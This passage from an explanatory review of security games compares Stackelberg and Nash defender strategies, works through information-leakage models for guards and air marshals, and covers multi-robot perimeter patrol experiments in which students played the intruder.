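| T2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| T3 or T4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose T1. If she always guards T1 and T2, he prefers T2, and she gets −2. If she guards them half the time, he earns 3.5 by attacking either one. The Stackelberg model assumes that he breaks ties in her favour, so he attacks T1, and she gets 9.5. But an attacker who does not know her probabilities infers that she has no reason to guard T3 or T4, because he would never attack them. He therefore expects her to guard T1 and T2, and attacks T2.

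The result can also fail when the attacker strikes two targets at once. In a second counterexample, the defender has one guard, who can cover any one of three targets. The attacker always strikes T1 and either T2 or T3. The defender loses 9 from an attack on T2 if the guard is there and 10 if not, so guarding T2 is useful mainly as a deterrent. If the attacker knows her probabilities, she can divide the guard's time equally between T1 and T2, which makes T3 as attractive to him as T2. If he doesn't know them, she cannot deter him, and she does better to keep the guard at T1, where guarding reduces her loss by 2.

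| Game and strategy | Attacker does not know the probabilities | Attacker knows them |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted schedules, Nash: always guards T1 and T2 | −2 | −2 |
| Restricted schedules, Stackelberg: guards them half the time | −2.5 | 9.5 |
| Two attacks, Nash: always guards T1 | −10 | −10 |
| Two attacks, Stackelberg: guards T1 and T2 half the time each | −10.5 | −2 |

The defender gains when the attacker learns her probabilities, by 11.5 in the first game and 8 in the second. She loses 0.5 by playing the Stackelberg strategy against an attacker who does not know her probabilities, but 11.5 or 8 by playing the Nash strategy against one who would have known them. If an uninformed attacker keeps expecting the Nash strategy, the defender should choose the Stackelberg strategy once the chance that the attacker knows her probabilities is above about 4% in the first game and 6% in the second.

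Restoring the subset condition in the first game removes the dilemma. The guard can then always cover T2 and also cover T1 two thirds of the time, which gives the attacker 3 at either target. If he knows these probabilities, he attacks T1 and she gets 9.67. If he doesn't, he attacks T2 and she gets −2, the most she could have got there. The theorem guarantees that the same strategy is right in both cases, but her payoff can still differ between them.

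The theorem does not strictly cover ARMOR, although Korzhyk and his co-authors present it as a key example. The theorem assumes only one type of attacker, while ARMOR's model of the dog patrols had four. The second counterexample still works if its two attacks come from two equally likely types of attacker, one interested only in T1 and the other only in T2 and T3. All the payoffs halve, and the Nash and Stackelberg strategies differ as much as before.

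Federal air marshals break the subset condition because they have to fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle leave one leg unguarded by flying it as an ordinary passenger, but she would have to commit to not stopping a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe her.

Korzhyk and his co-authors generated 1,000 random games with 10 targets for each combination of settings, and checked whether a Stackelberg strategy for each game belonged to any Nash equilibrium. With one attack and one target per schedule, it always did. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, it belonged to none in generally fewer than 6% of games, and these exceptions disappeared as the number of schedules grew. Air marshals have many possible tours, mostly of two flights, which suggests that their Stackelberg strategy would usually also be a Nash strategy against a single attack. Exceptions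 were much more common when the attacker could strike two or three targets. These counts don't measure how much the defender loses by choosing the wrong strategy.

### When the defender doesn't know what he knows

For the remaining cases, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proposes a larger game in which the attacker has probability p of learning the defender's probabilities before he attacks. The defender chooses them without knowing whether he will learn them. At p = 1 this is the Stackelberg game, and at p = 0 the two sides move at the same time. If a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, the defender can play it in equilibrium at every p.

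Otherwise the solution can be quite different. Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, gives an example as a plain table of payoffs, but it has the structure of a security game with restricted schedules. One guard covers either the left pair of targets or the right pair, and each pair has an outer target and an inner one. If the attacker chooses an outer target, the defender gets 10 and the attacker 0 if it is guarded, and they get 9 and 10 if it is not. If he chooses an inner target, the defender gets 1 and the attacker 8 if it is guarded, and they get 0 and 9 if it is not.

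If the attacker knows that the defender guards the right pair of targets eight times in nine, he is willing to attack the outer left target, and she earns about 9.1. If he cannot learn her probabilities, she guards each pair half the time in equilibrium, he attacks an inner target, and she earns 0.5.

Now suppose he learns her probabilities 99% of the time. If she always favoured the right pair, an attacker who had not learned them would expect this and attack the outer left target. She would then gain by switching to the left pair. An informed attacker would move to the outer right target, which earns her the same 9.1, but an uninformed one would still attack the outer left target, which is now much better guarded. So she cannot always favour the same pair. In equilibrium, she tosses a coin to decide which pair to favour. Both kinds of attacker know she does this, but only an informed one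 learns which pair she picked.

The defender can choose from infinitely many sets of probabilities, so a computer can't list them all. Korzhyk's algorithm starts with a few, solves the game restricted to those, and looks for another set that would give her a better result against the attacker's strategy in that solution. It adds that set and repeats until no other set would improve her result.

### An attacker who watches for a few days

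Real attackers are likely to know something about the probabilities, but not their exact values. In the model of An and colleagues, the attacker watches for a fixed number of days and sees the whole deployment each day, for example by driving round all the airport entrances. He then attacks the target that looks best given his beliefs. The defender knows how many days he will watch and what he believed at the start, but not which days he will choose, so she cannot change her behaviour while he is watching.

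The attacker updates his beliefs using Bayes' rule. In the simplest version, he behaves as if he had already seen every possible deployment once. His estimate of a deployment's probability is the number of days he saw it plus one, divided by the number of days he watched plus the number of possible deployments. If there are two targets and one guard, and he sees her at target 1 on the only day he watches, he estimates a 2/3 probability that she is guarding target 1 on any given day.

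An and colleagues apply this to a zero-sum game in which an unguarded target 1 is worth 1 to the attacker, an unguarded target 2 is worth 0.99, and a guarded target is worth nothing.

| Days watched | Defender's best expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.497 |
| 2 | −0.469 |
| Enough to know the probabilities | −0.497 |

With no observations, the attacker thinks both targets are equally well guarded and attacks target 1, so the defender can always guard target 1 and lose nothing. After one day of watching, he attacks whichever target he saw unguarded, so she has to divide her time almost equally. After two days, he may have seen each target guarded once. He then again thinks they are equally well guarded and attacks target 1, so she gains by guarding target 1 more often, about 61% of the time.

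The second day of watching therefore helps the defender, even though the game is zero-sum. The proof that a free look cannot hurt the attacker does not apply here, because it assumed that he knows her strategy. Here he starts from a mistaken belief that she knows about and can exploit. An attacker who considered her incentives would not assume that the targets were equally guarded just because he had seen each guarded once.

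The defender takes a risk by exploiting the attacker's mistake. If she spends 61% of the time guarding target 1 and he knows this, he attacks target 2 and she gets −0.604. The Stackelberg strategy guarantees her −0.497 whatever he believes, because her payoff is the same whichever target he attacks. By exploiting his mistake, she risks losing about 0.11 to gain about 0.03.

The potential gains were much larger in random games that were not zero-sum. An and colleagues used five targets and one guard, with defender payoffs between 0 and 100 for a guarded target and between −100 and 0 for an unguarded one. They measured how much the defender lost by preparing for the wrong number of days instead of the right one.

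| Days the attacker watches | Prepared for 1 day | Prepared for 5 days | Prepared for 10 days | Stackelberg strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 41.0 | 21.7 | 0 | 26.2 |

The defender lost less by overestimating the number of days the attacker watched than by underestimating it. The Stackelberg strategy usually did worse than a strategy based on a wrong guess, but against an attacker who watched for ten days, it did better than a strategy prepared for one, two or three.

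These figures depend heavily on how slowly the attacker learns. In the standard setting of the experiments, he starts out as if he had already seen each of the five deployments 11 times, or 55 days in all. If he then watched for ten days and saw the guard at the same target every time, he would still put its coverage probability at only 21/65, or 32%. An and colleagues found that the defender's utility fell as the attacker learned faster.

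The attacker's starting belief also matters. When An and colleagues based it on the Stackelberg strategy for a zero-sum version of the game, the defender gained less by planning for limited surveillance. As the attacker watched for more days, the defender's utility tended to fall and her best strategy approached the Stackelberg strategy. They found similar results using payoffs from the airport's dog patrols, with eight terminals and one team.

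The attacker can also choose how many days to watch. In An and colleagues' model, each day of watching delays the attack and may get him caught. Without these drawbacks, he would keep watching until he knew the probabilities, and the Stackelberg strategy would be the right defence.

Earlier models of imperfect knowledge did not include the attacker's surveillance. One let the attacker hold any belief within a set distance of the true probabilities, and another drew on psychological research into how people misjudge probabilities. An and colleagues object that both need parameters tuned by hand. Their model avoids those parameters, but the defender has to know the attacker's starting belief and estimate how long he watched, and airport police rarely have good evidence of either.

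## One leaked target: four targets and two guards

ARMOR's attacker knows the checkpoint probabilities but nothing about today's checkpoints. Yet a driver approaching on one road can see whether it has a checkpoint, and he may still have time to take another road. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies an attacker who knows the defender's strategy and also learns whether one target is guarded, through his own surveillance or from an insider. The paper calls this information leakage.

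In their example, two guards protect four targets. Each day the defender can guard any of the six pairs of targets. The attacker strikes one target, the attack ends at once, and the game is zero-sum.

| Target | Defender's utility if guarded | Defender's utility if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | −1 |

If target 1 has coverage probability x, an attack there gives the defender x − 2(1 − x) = 3x − 2 on average. With the same coverage, an attack on target 3 gives her 3x − 1. A blind attacker picks the target that is worst for her, so she does best by making all four equal. With two guards, she does this by covering targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, which gives her an average of 0 at every target.

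### Same coverage, different results

These four probabilities do not determine which targets she guards together. She could guard 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, and 3 and 4 with probability 1/3. Suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 is guarded. If it is, he knows that targets 3 and 4 are unguarded and attacks one of them, so she gets −1. If it isn't, he attacks target 1 and she gets −2. On average she gets 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (−2) = −4/3.

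The defender could also use all six pairs of targets. Xu and colleagues give targets 1 and 2 a probability of 10/27, targets 3 and 4 a probability of 1/27, and each of the other four pairs 4/27. The coverage probabilities are the same as before. But when the attacker sees a guard at target 1, he knows only that target 2 is guarded with probability 5/9 and targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. She gets −1/3 whichever of these three he attacks. When he sees no guard at target 1, she still gets −2, so her average is −8/9.

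No other way of achieving this coverage does better against him. Target 1 is unguarded a third of the time, which always gives her −2. The rest of the time, she has one guard left for three targets and can guarantee at most −1/3.

To improve on −8/9, the defender has to change the coverage. Her best strategy is to guard target 1 every day and put the second guard at target 2 with probability 5/9 and at targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The attacker then learns nothing by looking at target 1, and the defender gets −1/3. A blind attacker would also strike one of the other three targets, so she gets −1/3 against him too. The value against the blind attacker is not in the paper but follows from its payoffs, as do the numbers in the last column of this table.

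| Strategy | Meets a blind attacker | Meets one who sees target 1 | Meets one who sees target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared for a blind attacker: two pairs | 0 | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| Prepared for a blind attacker: all six pairs | 0 | −8/9 | −8/9 |
| Prepared for a leak at target 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −13/9 |

If target 1 leaks, the loss from being observed and the loss from needless caution are both 1/3. The loss from ignoring observation is 1 or 5/9, depending on which pairs of targets the defender happens to guard.

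The strategy that protects her against a leak at target 1 is the worst of the three if the attacker watches target 2. When he sees a guard there, he knows that the other is at target 1 and that targets 3 and 4 are empty. When he sees none, he attacks target 2. If he can choose which target to watch, she should use the six-pair strategy, because it earns −8/9 whichever target he watches and no strategy guarantees more.

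The defender's best strategy also depends on how likely a leak is. Suppose target 1 leaks with probability q and the attacker otherwise sees nothing. The six-pair strategy then gives the defender −8q/9 on average, while always guarding target 1 gives her −1/3. The two are equal at q = 3/8, and no third strategy beats both. Below q = 3/8 she should keep the original coverage and spread it over all six pairs, and above it she should guard target 1 every day.

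### A linear program with pairs

An attacker who has seen target i wants to know how likely target j is to be guarded, given what he saw. That depends on how often the defender guards both. Write x(i) for the coverage probability of target i and x(i, j) for the probability that i and j are both guarded. Let r(j) and c(j) be the defender's utility from an attack on j when it is guarded and when it is not. If target i leaks, her expected utility is the sum of two parts:

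1. u(i), from the days when i is guarded, is the smallest value over all targets j of r(j) × x(i, j) + c(j) × [x(i) − x(i, j)].
2. v(i), from the days when i is unguarded, is the smallest value over all targets j of r(j) × [x(j) − x(i, j)] + c(j) × [1 − x(i) − x(j) + x(i, j)].

For an attack on i itself, x(i, i) is x(i). In the six-pair strategy, x(1) = 18/27 and x(1, 2) = 10/27, so an attack on target 2 contributes 10/27 − 2 × 8/27 = −6/27 to the first part. An attack on target 3 or 4 contributes the same amount. The second part is −2 × 9/27 = −18/27, so the total is −24/27 = −8/9.

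Xu and colleagues consider two kinds of leak. With random leaks, target i leaks with a known probability p(i), and nothing leaks with probability p(0). The defender maximises p(0) × u plus the sum of p(i) × [u(i) + v(i)] over all targets, where u is her utility against a blind attacker. With adversarial leaks, the attacker chooses which target to watch and succeeds with probability 1 − p(0). The defender then maximises p(0) × u + [1 − p(0)] × w, where w is at most u(i) + v(i) for every target i.

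Both are linear programs, because the smallest value over all targets can be written as one constraint per target. The difficulty is making sure that some strategy produces the numbers x(i, j), each of which must equal the total probability of the guard placements that cover both i and j. There are six placements for two guards and four targets, but 184,756 for 10 guards and 20 targets.

### Why the problem is hard

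Without leaks, nobody needs to list the placements. Any coverage probabilities between 0 and 1 are possible as long as they add up to no more than the number of guards. Xu and colleagues show that the pair probabilities almost certainly have no such short description. They use the densest-subgraph problem, which asks for the k points in a network that have the most links among them. This problem is known to be NP-hard, and they turn it into a guarding problem:

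1. Treat each point in the network as a target and give the defender k guards.
2. Look for the possible pair probabilities that make the sum of x(i, j) over all linked pairs as large as possible.
3. If she always uses the same placement, this sum is the number of links among the guarded points. A randomised strategy gives an average of such numbers, so it can't beat the best single placement.
4. A fast method for step 2 would therefore also find the k points with the most links.

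A common way to avoid listing every placement is to start with a few and search for others that would improve the result, as Korzhyk's algorithm does. Here, that search must find the k targets whose pairs have the highest total weight. This is the densest-k-subgraph problem with weighted links, so it is also NP-hard.

These proofs cover only steps in the known methods, which a different method might avoid. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) cites the earlier work as proof that finding the best strategy is itself NP-hard. *Information as a Double-Edged Sword in Strategic Interactions* (Xu, 2018) more cautiously calls the result strong evidence of this and leaves the question open.

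The problem becomes easy if only a few targets can leak, because only pairs that include one of them matter. The search for a better placement can then try every choice of which of these targets to guard. For each choice, every other target has a score that does not depend on which of the others are guarded, so the remaining guards go to the targets with the highest scores. With five targets that can leak, there are at most 32 choices, however many targets there are in total.

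### Choosing guards less predictably

When any target can leak, the defender can keep the coverage probabilities that are best against a blind attacker but choose guard assignments in a way that reveals less. Comb sampling, the standard method, reveals too much. It treats each guard as a column one unit high and stacks the targets in the columns, giving each target a height equal to its coverage probability. Whatever does not fit in one column continues at the bottom of the next. It then draws a random height and guards the targets at that height.

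In the four-target example, comb sampling guards targets 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 4, with probability 1/3 each. Target 4 is empty whenever target 1 is guarded, so if target 1 leaks, the defender gets −4/3, the same as with two pairs. With n targets, comb sampling never uses more than n + 1 placements.

Xu and colleagues propose three alternatives. They do not try them on the four-target example, but it is small enough to work out by hand.

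The simplest option is to shuffle the targets before each draw. This leaves the coverage probabilities unchanged and raises the defender's utility in the example from −4/3 to −1.

The second is to choose the strategy with the highest entropy among all those with the right coverage. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. It is the sum of −p × ln p over all placements, where p is the placement's probability. In this strategy, every target has a weight, and the probability of a placement is proportional to the product of the weights of the targets it guards. In the example, targets 1 and 2 have a weight of 2.73 and targets 3 and 4 have a weight of 1. The defender earns −0.91 whichever target leaks, which is close to the best possible guarantee of −0.89. A computer can draw placements from this strategy without listing them all, by going through the targets one at a time and deciding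 whether to guard each.

The third method picks the guarded targets one by one, with probabilities proportional to their coverage, and never picks the same target twice. This changes the coverage slightly, so in the example the defender gets −0.1 against a blind attacker and −1 if target 1 leaks. The method's advantage is that, as Xu proves for a version of it, a defender with many guards can cancel out the leak by using about 1.58 times as many. Whatever the attacker learns about one target, every other target is then at least as likely to be guarded as it was with the original number of guards and no leak.

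### How much a leak costs

Xu and colleagues compared comb sampling, the three alternatives and the exact optimum. One test was a zero-sum game that used the payoffs from the Los Angeles airport checkpoints, with terrorists as the only attackers. The others used random games with 20 targets and 10 guards, in which the defender's utility was between 0 and 10 for a guarded target and between −10 and 0 for an unguarded one. They averaged the results over 50 games and raised the probability of a leak from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

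In the random games, the optimal strategy lost about half as much to the leak as comb sampling did, so planning for the leak could avoid about half of comb sampling's loss. With the airport payoffs, the optimal strategy lost about 65% as much, so only about 35% of the loss was avoidable.

For any fixed strategy, the defender's average loss rises linearly with the probability of a leak. A defender who knows that probability can adapt, so her loss rises more slowly at high probabilities. In the four-target example it stops rising at 3/8. In the experiments, picking guards one by one did worse than comb sampling when leaks were rare, but did better once the leak probability reached 0.3 to 0.4. Leaks did more damage when the attacker chose the target than when it was random.

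Shuffled comb sampling and the highest-entropy strategy gave almost identical results, and both were close to the optimum when any target could leak. When only five targets could leak, the optimal strategy lost little compared with no leak, probably because the defender could concentrate on those five. Computing the optimum took about three minutes per game, while the other methods took seconds.

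All the random games had 20 targets, so they do not show how the loss from being observed changes with the number of targets, but a simpler game gives some idea. Suppose there are n equally valuable targets and k guards, and the defender loses 1 if the attacker strikes an unguarded target and nothing otherwise. If the attacker can choose one target to watch, the defender's best strategy is to guard k targets chosen uniformly at random. The loss from being observed is then (1 − k/n) × k/(n − 1).

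| Targets | Guards | Utility against a blind attacker | Loss from being observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | −0.90 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 10 | −0.50 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 100 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

The attacker's gain depends mainly on the share of targets that are guarded, and the number of targets makes little difference. With 20 targets and 10 guards, 0.25 of his 0.26 gain comes from the days when he finds the watched target unguarded and attacks it, and only 0.01 comes from what he infers about the other targets. Better randomisation can reduce what he infers, but not what he sees directly.

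Comb sampling does much worse in this game. Every coverage probability is 1/2, so it uses only two placements, one covering the odd-numbered targets and one covering the even-numbered ones. An attacker who sees any one target knows where all the guards are and always succeeds. The defender loses 0.5 to the leak instead of 0.26, about the same ratio as in the random games.

### Several leaks, patrols and flights

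Xu and colleagues simplified the problem by allowing only one leak and letting the defender guard any set of targets. Their 2017 paper drops both simplifications. It proves that if the defender uses all her guards, learning whether one target is guarded always gives information about the others, unless that target is always or never guarded. They call this the curse of correlation.

Xu illustrates it with one air marshal, two outbound flights (A1 and A2) and two return flights (B1 and B2). The marshal should be on A1 and B1 with probability 2/3 each and on A2 and B2 with probability 1/3 each. Most scheduling programs use as few schedules as possible to save computing time, so they would send her on A1 and B1 two times in three and on A2 and B2 otherwise. Anyone who learns from a tweet that she is on A2 then knows that B1 is unprotected. The highest-entropy strategy picks her outbound and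 return flights independently, so knowing her outbound flight doesn't help an attacker predict her return flight.

In tests with 60 flights, the attacker watched two random outbound flights and then struck a return flight. He did much better than a blind attacker against the standard schedules, but little better against the highest-entropy strategy. In games with 100 flights, the standard method used 53 different schedules on average. A sample of 100,000 draws from the highest-entropy strategy contained 99,997 different schedules.

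Xu and colleagues found much the same for two patrollers moving among nine areas over nine time steps. Even an attacker who saw six of the nine areas at the start gained little if he had to strike at the end. The highest-entropy strategy looks better here than in the 2015 experiments partly because the attacker could not strike the targets he had watched. He could benefit only from what he inferred, and high entropy weakens those inferences.

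Another experiment, with 20 targets, 6 guards and a single leak, tested what happens when the defender is wrong about the leak. The strategy designed for a specific leak was best when she knew exactly which target leaked. It did worse than the highest-entropy strategy when she had only a rough idea, or when the attacker had tricked her into expecting a leak that did not exist. The exact method could handle only 25 to 30 targets, while the entropy methods solved games with 300 targets within two minutes.

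Finding the highest-entropy strategy can be hard. For patrols in general it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-hard problem, even with only two time steps. Fast methods exist when there are few patrollers or when every marshal flies a round trip. The exact method for flights handles only about 300 of them, and the US air marshal service has to consider about 30,000 a day, so the researchers also developed a faster approximation.

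Xu also compared highest-entropy routes with past ranger patrols in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area. Over 90 days, the new method produced 61, 22 and 34 different routes at three patrol posts, compared with 4, 33 and 5 in the past. At the first post, its routes covered 15 of the 19 places where a statistical model predicted poaching, compared with 4 for the old routes. But the predicted poachers do not react to the patrols, so this test does not measure how well the routes work against poachers who watch the rangers.

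Other researchers have studied leaks outside patrols. *Adversarial Leakage in Games* (Alon, Emek and colleagues) lets the adversary learn the answers to a fixed number of yes-or-no questions about the action the other player actually drew. A leak about one target answers one such question. *Computing Optimal Mixed Strategies for Terrorist Plot Detection Games* (2017) applies the idea to a security agency that monitors suspects, when hackers or insiders may reveal whom it is watching.

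The work on patrols and flights still assumes a zero-sum game, so the defender cannot gain by deliberately disclosing information. It also assumes that an attack is instantaneous, so a guard who arrives later cannot stop it. If an attack takes time, the guard may be able to interrupt it, and the attacker also has to predict where the guard will go next.

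## Robots around a fence: 68 people try to get past

In *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol*, Agmon, Sadov and colleagues (2008) studied a team of robots that patrol a closed fence and try to interrupt attacks that take time to complete. Earlier work had looked for the best patrol against an intruder who knows everything about it. Agmon and colleagues asked whether that patrol also works well against an intruder who knows less.

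The model divides the fence into segments, each of which a robot crosses in one time step. The robots all face the same way, with d empty segments between neighboring robots. At every step they either move forward one segment, with probability p, or turn around, with probability 1 − p. A turn takes one step, during which they stay where they are. All the robots turn together, so the spacing never changes. The intruder picks a segment and needs t steps to get through it. He fails if a robot enters that segment in the meantime, and the defender's utility is the probability that he fails.

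The defender knows t and chooses only p. At p = 1 the robots circle forever without turning, in a steady patrol. If t is at least d, the steady patrol catches every intruder. If t is less than about half of d, some segment is always out of reach of every robot, and an informed intruder gets through whatever the defender does. The choice of p matters when t is between these limits.

In *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus (2014) prove that robots defend best against a fully informed intruder when they are equally spaced and all turn at the same time. A robot is less likely to reach a distant segment in time than a near one, and moving two robots closer together widens a gap elsewhere on the fence.

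### The chance that a robot arrives in time

Suppose there are three empty segments, numbered 1 to 3, between neighbouring robots, and the intruder needs two steps. Segment 1 is next to the robot facing into the gap, and segment 3 is next to the robot facing away from it.

- A robot reaches segment 1 in time if the robots go forward at the first step, which has probability p.
- A robot reaches segment 2 if they go forward twice, which has probability p².
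- Only the robot beyond segment 3 can reach it, by turning round and coming back, which has probability (1 − p)p.

With longer gaps there are too many possible paths to list, so the researchers use a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Because the robots move together, only two things matter: the intruder's place in the gap and which way the robots are facing. The calculation runs as follows:

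1. Create one state for each combination of place and direction, and a final state for "caught".
2. When the robots go forward, the intruder's place moves one segment nearer to the robot coming towards him. When they turn, his place stays the same and the direction changes.
3. Start from the intruder's segment and run the chain for t steps. The probability of having reached "caught" is the detection probability. The chain never leaves that state, so a second visit by a robot does not count twice.

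The detection probability for each segment is a polynomial in p. A fully informed intruder picks the segment where it is lowest, so the defender chooses p to make that lowest probability as high as possible. The best p is either at the peak of one segment's curve or where two curves cross, so a program needs to check only those points. In the three-segment example, the best choice is p = 1/2, which gives segments 2 and 3 a detection probability of 1/4 each.

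Buermann and Zhang (2022), in *Multi-robot adversarial patrolling strategies via lattice paths*, replaced the chain with formulas that count the robots' possible paths. This saved up to several hours of computing time.

### Why the steady patrol is best against a random intruder

An intruder who knows nothing may pick any segment with equal probability. Against him the steady patrol is best, and the proof comes down to counting:

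1. His chance of being caught is the average number of different segments that each robot enters in t steps, divided by d, as long as no two robots enter the same one.
2. A robot enters at most one new segment per step, so it can't enter more than t.
3. A robot that never turns enters exactly t. Since t is less than d, it enters none that another robot has entered, so the steady patrol catches him with probability t/d.
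4. A robot that turns wastes a step and then goes back over ground it has already covered, so it enters fewer than t.

In the three-segment example, the average detection probability is 2p/3, which is highest at p = 1.

An intruder who knows the steady patrol and can see the robots always beats it by starting as soon as a robot has passed. The adaptive attacker at node 2 in Lin and colleagues' paper does the same.

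Knowing p hardly helps an intruder who can't see the robots. Any place he picks on the fence is equally likely to be anywhere in a gap, so he is practically choosing at random. The figures for a random intruder can therefore also be used for one who can't see the robots.

Agmon and colleagues calculated results for 12 empty segments and an intruder who needs 11 steps. The steady patrol always reaches 11 of the segments in time but never the last one. The patrol with the best guarantee uses p = 0.82.

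| Strategy | Meets a blind attacker | Meets a watching attacker who knows p |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared for a blind attacker: steady patrol | 0.9167 | 0 |
| Prepared for a watching attacker: p = 0.82 | 0.575 | 0.4287 |

The loss from being observed is 0.488, the loss from ignoring observation is 0.429, and the loss from needless caution is 0.342. The guard with two doors lost little or nothing by being cautious, but the loss is large here because each turn uses up time in which a robot could have covered new ground. A defender choosing between these two patrols should pick the randomised one if the chance of facing an informed intruder is above 44%.

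### A compromise for partial knowledge

Most intruders have only partial knowledge. For them, Agmon and colleagues propose an algorithm called Combine, which gives each value of p two scores. The first is the average detection probability over all segments. The second is 1 minus the standard deviation of those probabilities, so it is higher when they vary less from segment to segment. Combine multiplies the first score by a weight w and the second by 1 − w, and picks the p with the highest total.

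The three-segment example shows what this does. With w = 1/2, Combine picks a p of about 0.73.

| Patrol | Random intruder | Fully informed intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, p = 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Combine, p = 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Best guarantee, p = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Combine's guarantee is a fifth lower than that of the patrol with the best guarantee, but it catches almost 50% more random intruders. However, it is a rule of thumb that doesn't model what a partly informed intruder would do, and its result depends on a weight that the designer has to choose. With 12 segments and t = 11, the version that Agmon and colleagues tested returned p = 1, so it was not a compromise.

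### The experiment

The researchers then let people play the intruder. The 68 players were senior computer science students, who took part as a course requirement. On a screen, each saw four simulated robots circling a pot of treasure and clicked on the segment where they wanted to break in. The game always displayed the distance between the robots and the time an intruder needed. It had three stages:

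1. Players saw a still picture, which showed where the robots were and which way they faced.
2. They watched the patrol for five seconds and then chose a segment, without learning whether they had succeeded.
3. They played for three minutes, trying as often as they liked and seeing the result each time.

The experiment used six combinations of d and t, with gaps of 8, 12 or 16 segments. In the first two stages, the researchers replayed each choice 100 times to estimate how often the robots would have caught the player.

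In the first stage the steady patrol caught significantly more intruders than either alternative (p < 0.01 in a t-test), and the patrol designed for a fully informed intruder did very badly. Players did not choose at random, and most picked one of the two middle segments. With 12 segments and t = 11, 28% picked the last segment, just behind a robot's back, which is the only one the steady patrol leaves open. The steady patrol would therefore have caught 72% of them, compared with 92% in theory if they had chosen at random. Some players were able to find the gap from the robots' direction in a still picture.

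After five seconds of watching, all three patrols had similar average detection rates. Combine did significantly better than the patrol for informed intruders when comparing the lowest and highest quarters of the detection rates. It also beat the steady patrol in the settings where the two differed (p < 0.01). These results are weaker evidence for Combine than a difference in averages would have been.

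In the third stage the patrol for informed intruders did best, and its lead over Combine was significant (p < 0.01) once the researchers excluded the first 30 seconds as a learning period. In the two settings where Combine was a steady patrol, it caught 30% or more of the attempts over the whole three minutes, but only 20% after the first 30 seconds. Intruders needed the longest to get through in these settings, so they should have been easiest to catch. A perfectly informed player would never have been caught, so the students were still making mistakes.

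### What the students could and could not show

Agmon and colleagues describe the three stages as little, some and nearly full knowledge. But players could see the robots' positions and directions in every stage, so none of them was a blind attacker. The stages differed in how well players knew the robots' strategy. The results fit the two-door example, where seeing the guard helped the intruder only if he also had a correct idea of how she moved.

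The third stage also mixes watching with trial and error. A player who failed could click again a moment later, while a real intruder may get only one attempt. Students with nothing to lose may take risks that a burglar would avoid, or think less hard about where to break in. Programs can replace people in some tests. In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025) compared random and fully informed intruders with one that learns a simulated patrol by watching it and then attacks once.

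Agmon and colleagues left the steady patrol out of the third stage, except where Combine produced it, because they expected players to figure it out and succeed almost every time, and players in early trials had found it boring. The evidence on how fast people learn the steady patrol therefore comes from only two of the six settings, and in both the patrol leaves only one segment open in each gap. With 16 segments and t = 9 it leaves seven open, so it would probably have failed faster there.

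Another limitation is that a single number describes the whole patrol, and the robots remember only which way they are facing. Buermann and Zhang's comparison suggests that even this much memory helps. On a closed fence, robots that had to turn round to change direction detected an informed intruder with a probability up to 0.4 higher than robots that could go either way at each step. Turning takes time, but these robots tend to keep going the way they are facing, which probably helps them reach distant segments. A robot with a longer memory could do no worse, since it could ignore the extra information.

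### Sixty seconds of watching

A year later, Agmon, Kraus and colleagues (2009) returned to partial knowledge in *Adversarial Uncertainty in Multi-Robot Patrol*, replacing Combine with a model of the intruder's mistakes. They assume that he has a rough idea of where the patrol is weak and chooses at random among the v weakest segments. At v = 1 he is fully informed. At v = d he chooses among all the segments, so the steady patrol is best. In a variant, he chooses among v neighbouring segments around the weakest one.

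This time 71 students watched each patrol for 60 seconds and then chose one segment, without feedback. With eight segments and t = 6, the patrol for v = 3 goes forward with probability 0.93, and the patrol for fully informed intruders does so with probability 0.70. The v = 3 patrol catches only 11% of intruders at its weakest segment, while the other patrol catches 24% at its own. But the v = 3 patrol caught significantly more of the students (p = 0.003).

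The reason is that few students found the weakest segment. Only about 29% did so against the patrol for informed intruders, which caught 49% of those who went elsewhere. Against the v = 3 patrol, about half chose one of the three weakest segments. That patrol caught 34% on average at those segments and 83% at the others. These figures imply that the v = 3 patrol caught roughly 58% of the students and the patrol for informed intruders roughly 42%.

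With 16 segments and t = 9, the patrol designed for v = 9 did best, but the difference was not statistically significant. The defender also has to guess v, much as the airport police had to guess how many days an attacker had watched.

In preliminary tests, students could not learn a randomised patrol from watching it for 5 or 30 seconds, and they chose arbitrarily. That may explain why the averages were so close in the second stage of the earlier experiment. Thirty seconds was enough against the steady patrol, which has an obvious pattern, and those players could also see whether each attempt worked.

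### Fully informed intruders and second attacks

The patrol for fully informed intruders always guarantees some chance of detection. In the later analysis by Agmon and colleagues, the guarantee is highest when t, the number of steps the intruder needs, is almost d, and it falls towards zero as t approaches half of d. The method also covers robots with unreliable sensors. A second visit to a segment then helps, because the robot may have missed the intruder the first time, but equal spacing and simultaneous turns are still best. *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* adds decoys that look like real robots but cannot detect anyone.

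All these models assume that a robot reports an intruder and carries on. If it has to stop and deal with the intruder, it leaves a gap in the patrol. *Multi-robot adversarial patrolling* (Sless Lin, Agmon and Kraus, 2019) studies two intruders who exploit this, with the second attacking only if a robot has caught the first. The gap is then twice as long as the others, and the remaining robots have to spread out again. The busy robot keeps watch over the segments near it for a while, because otherwise the team could not reach some of them.

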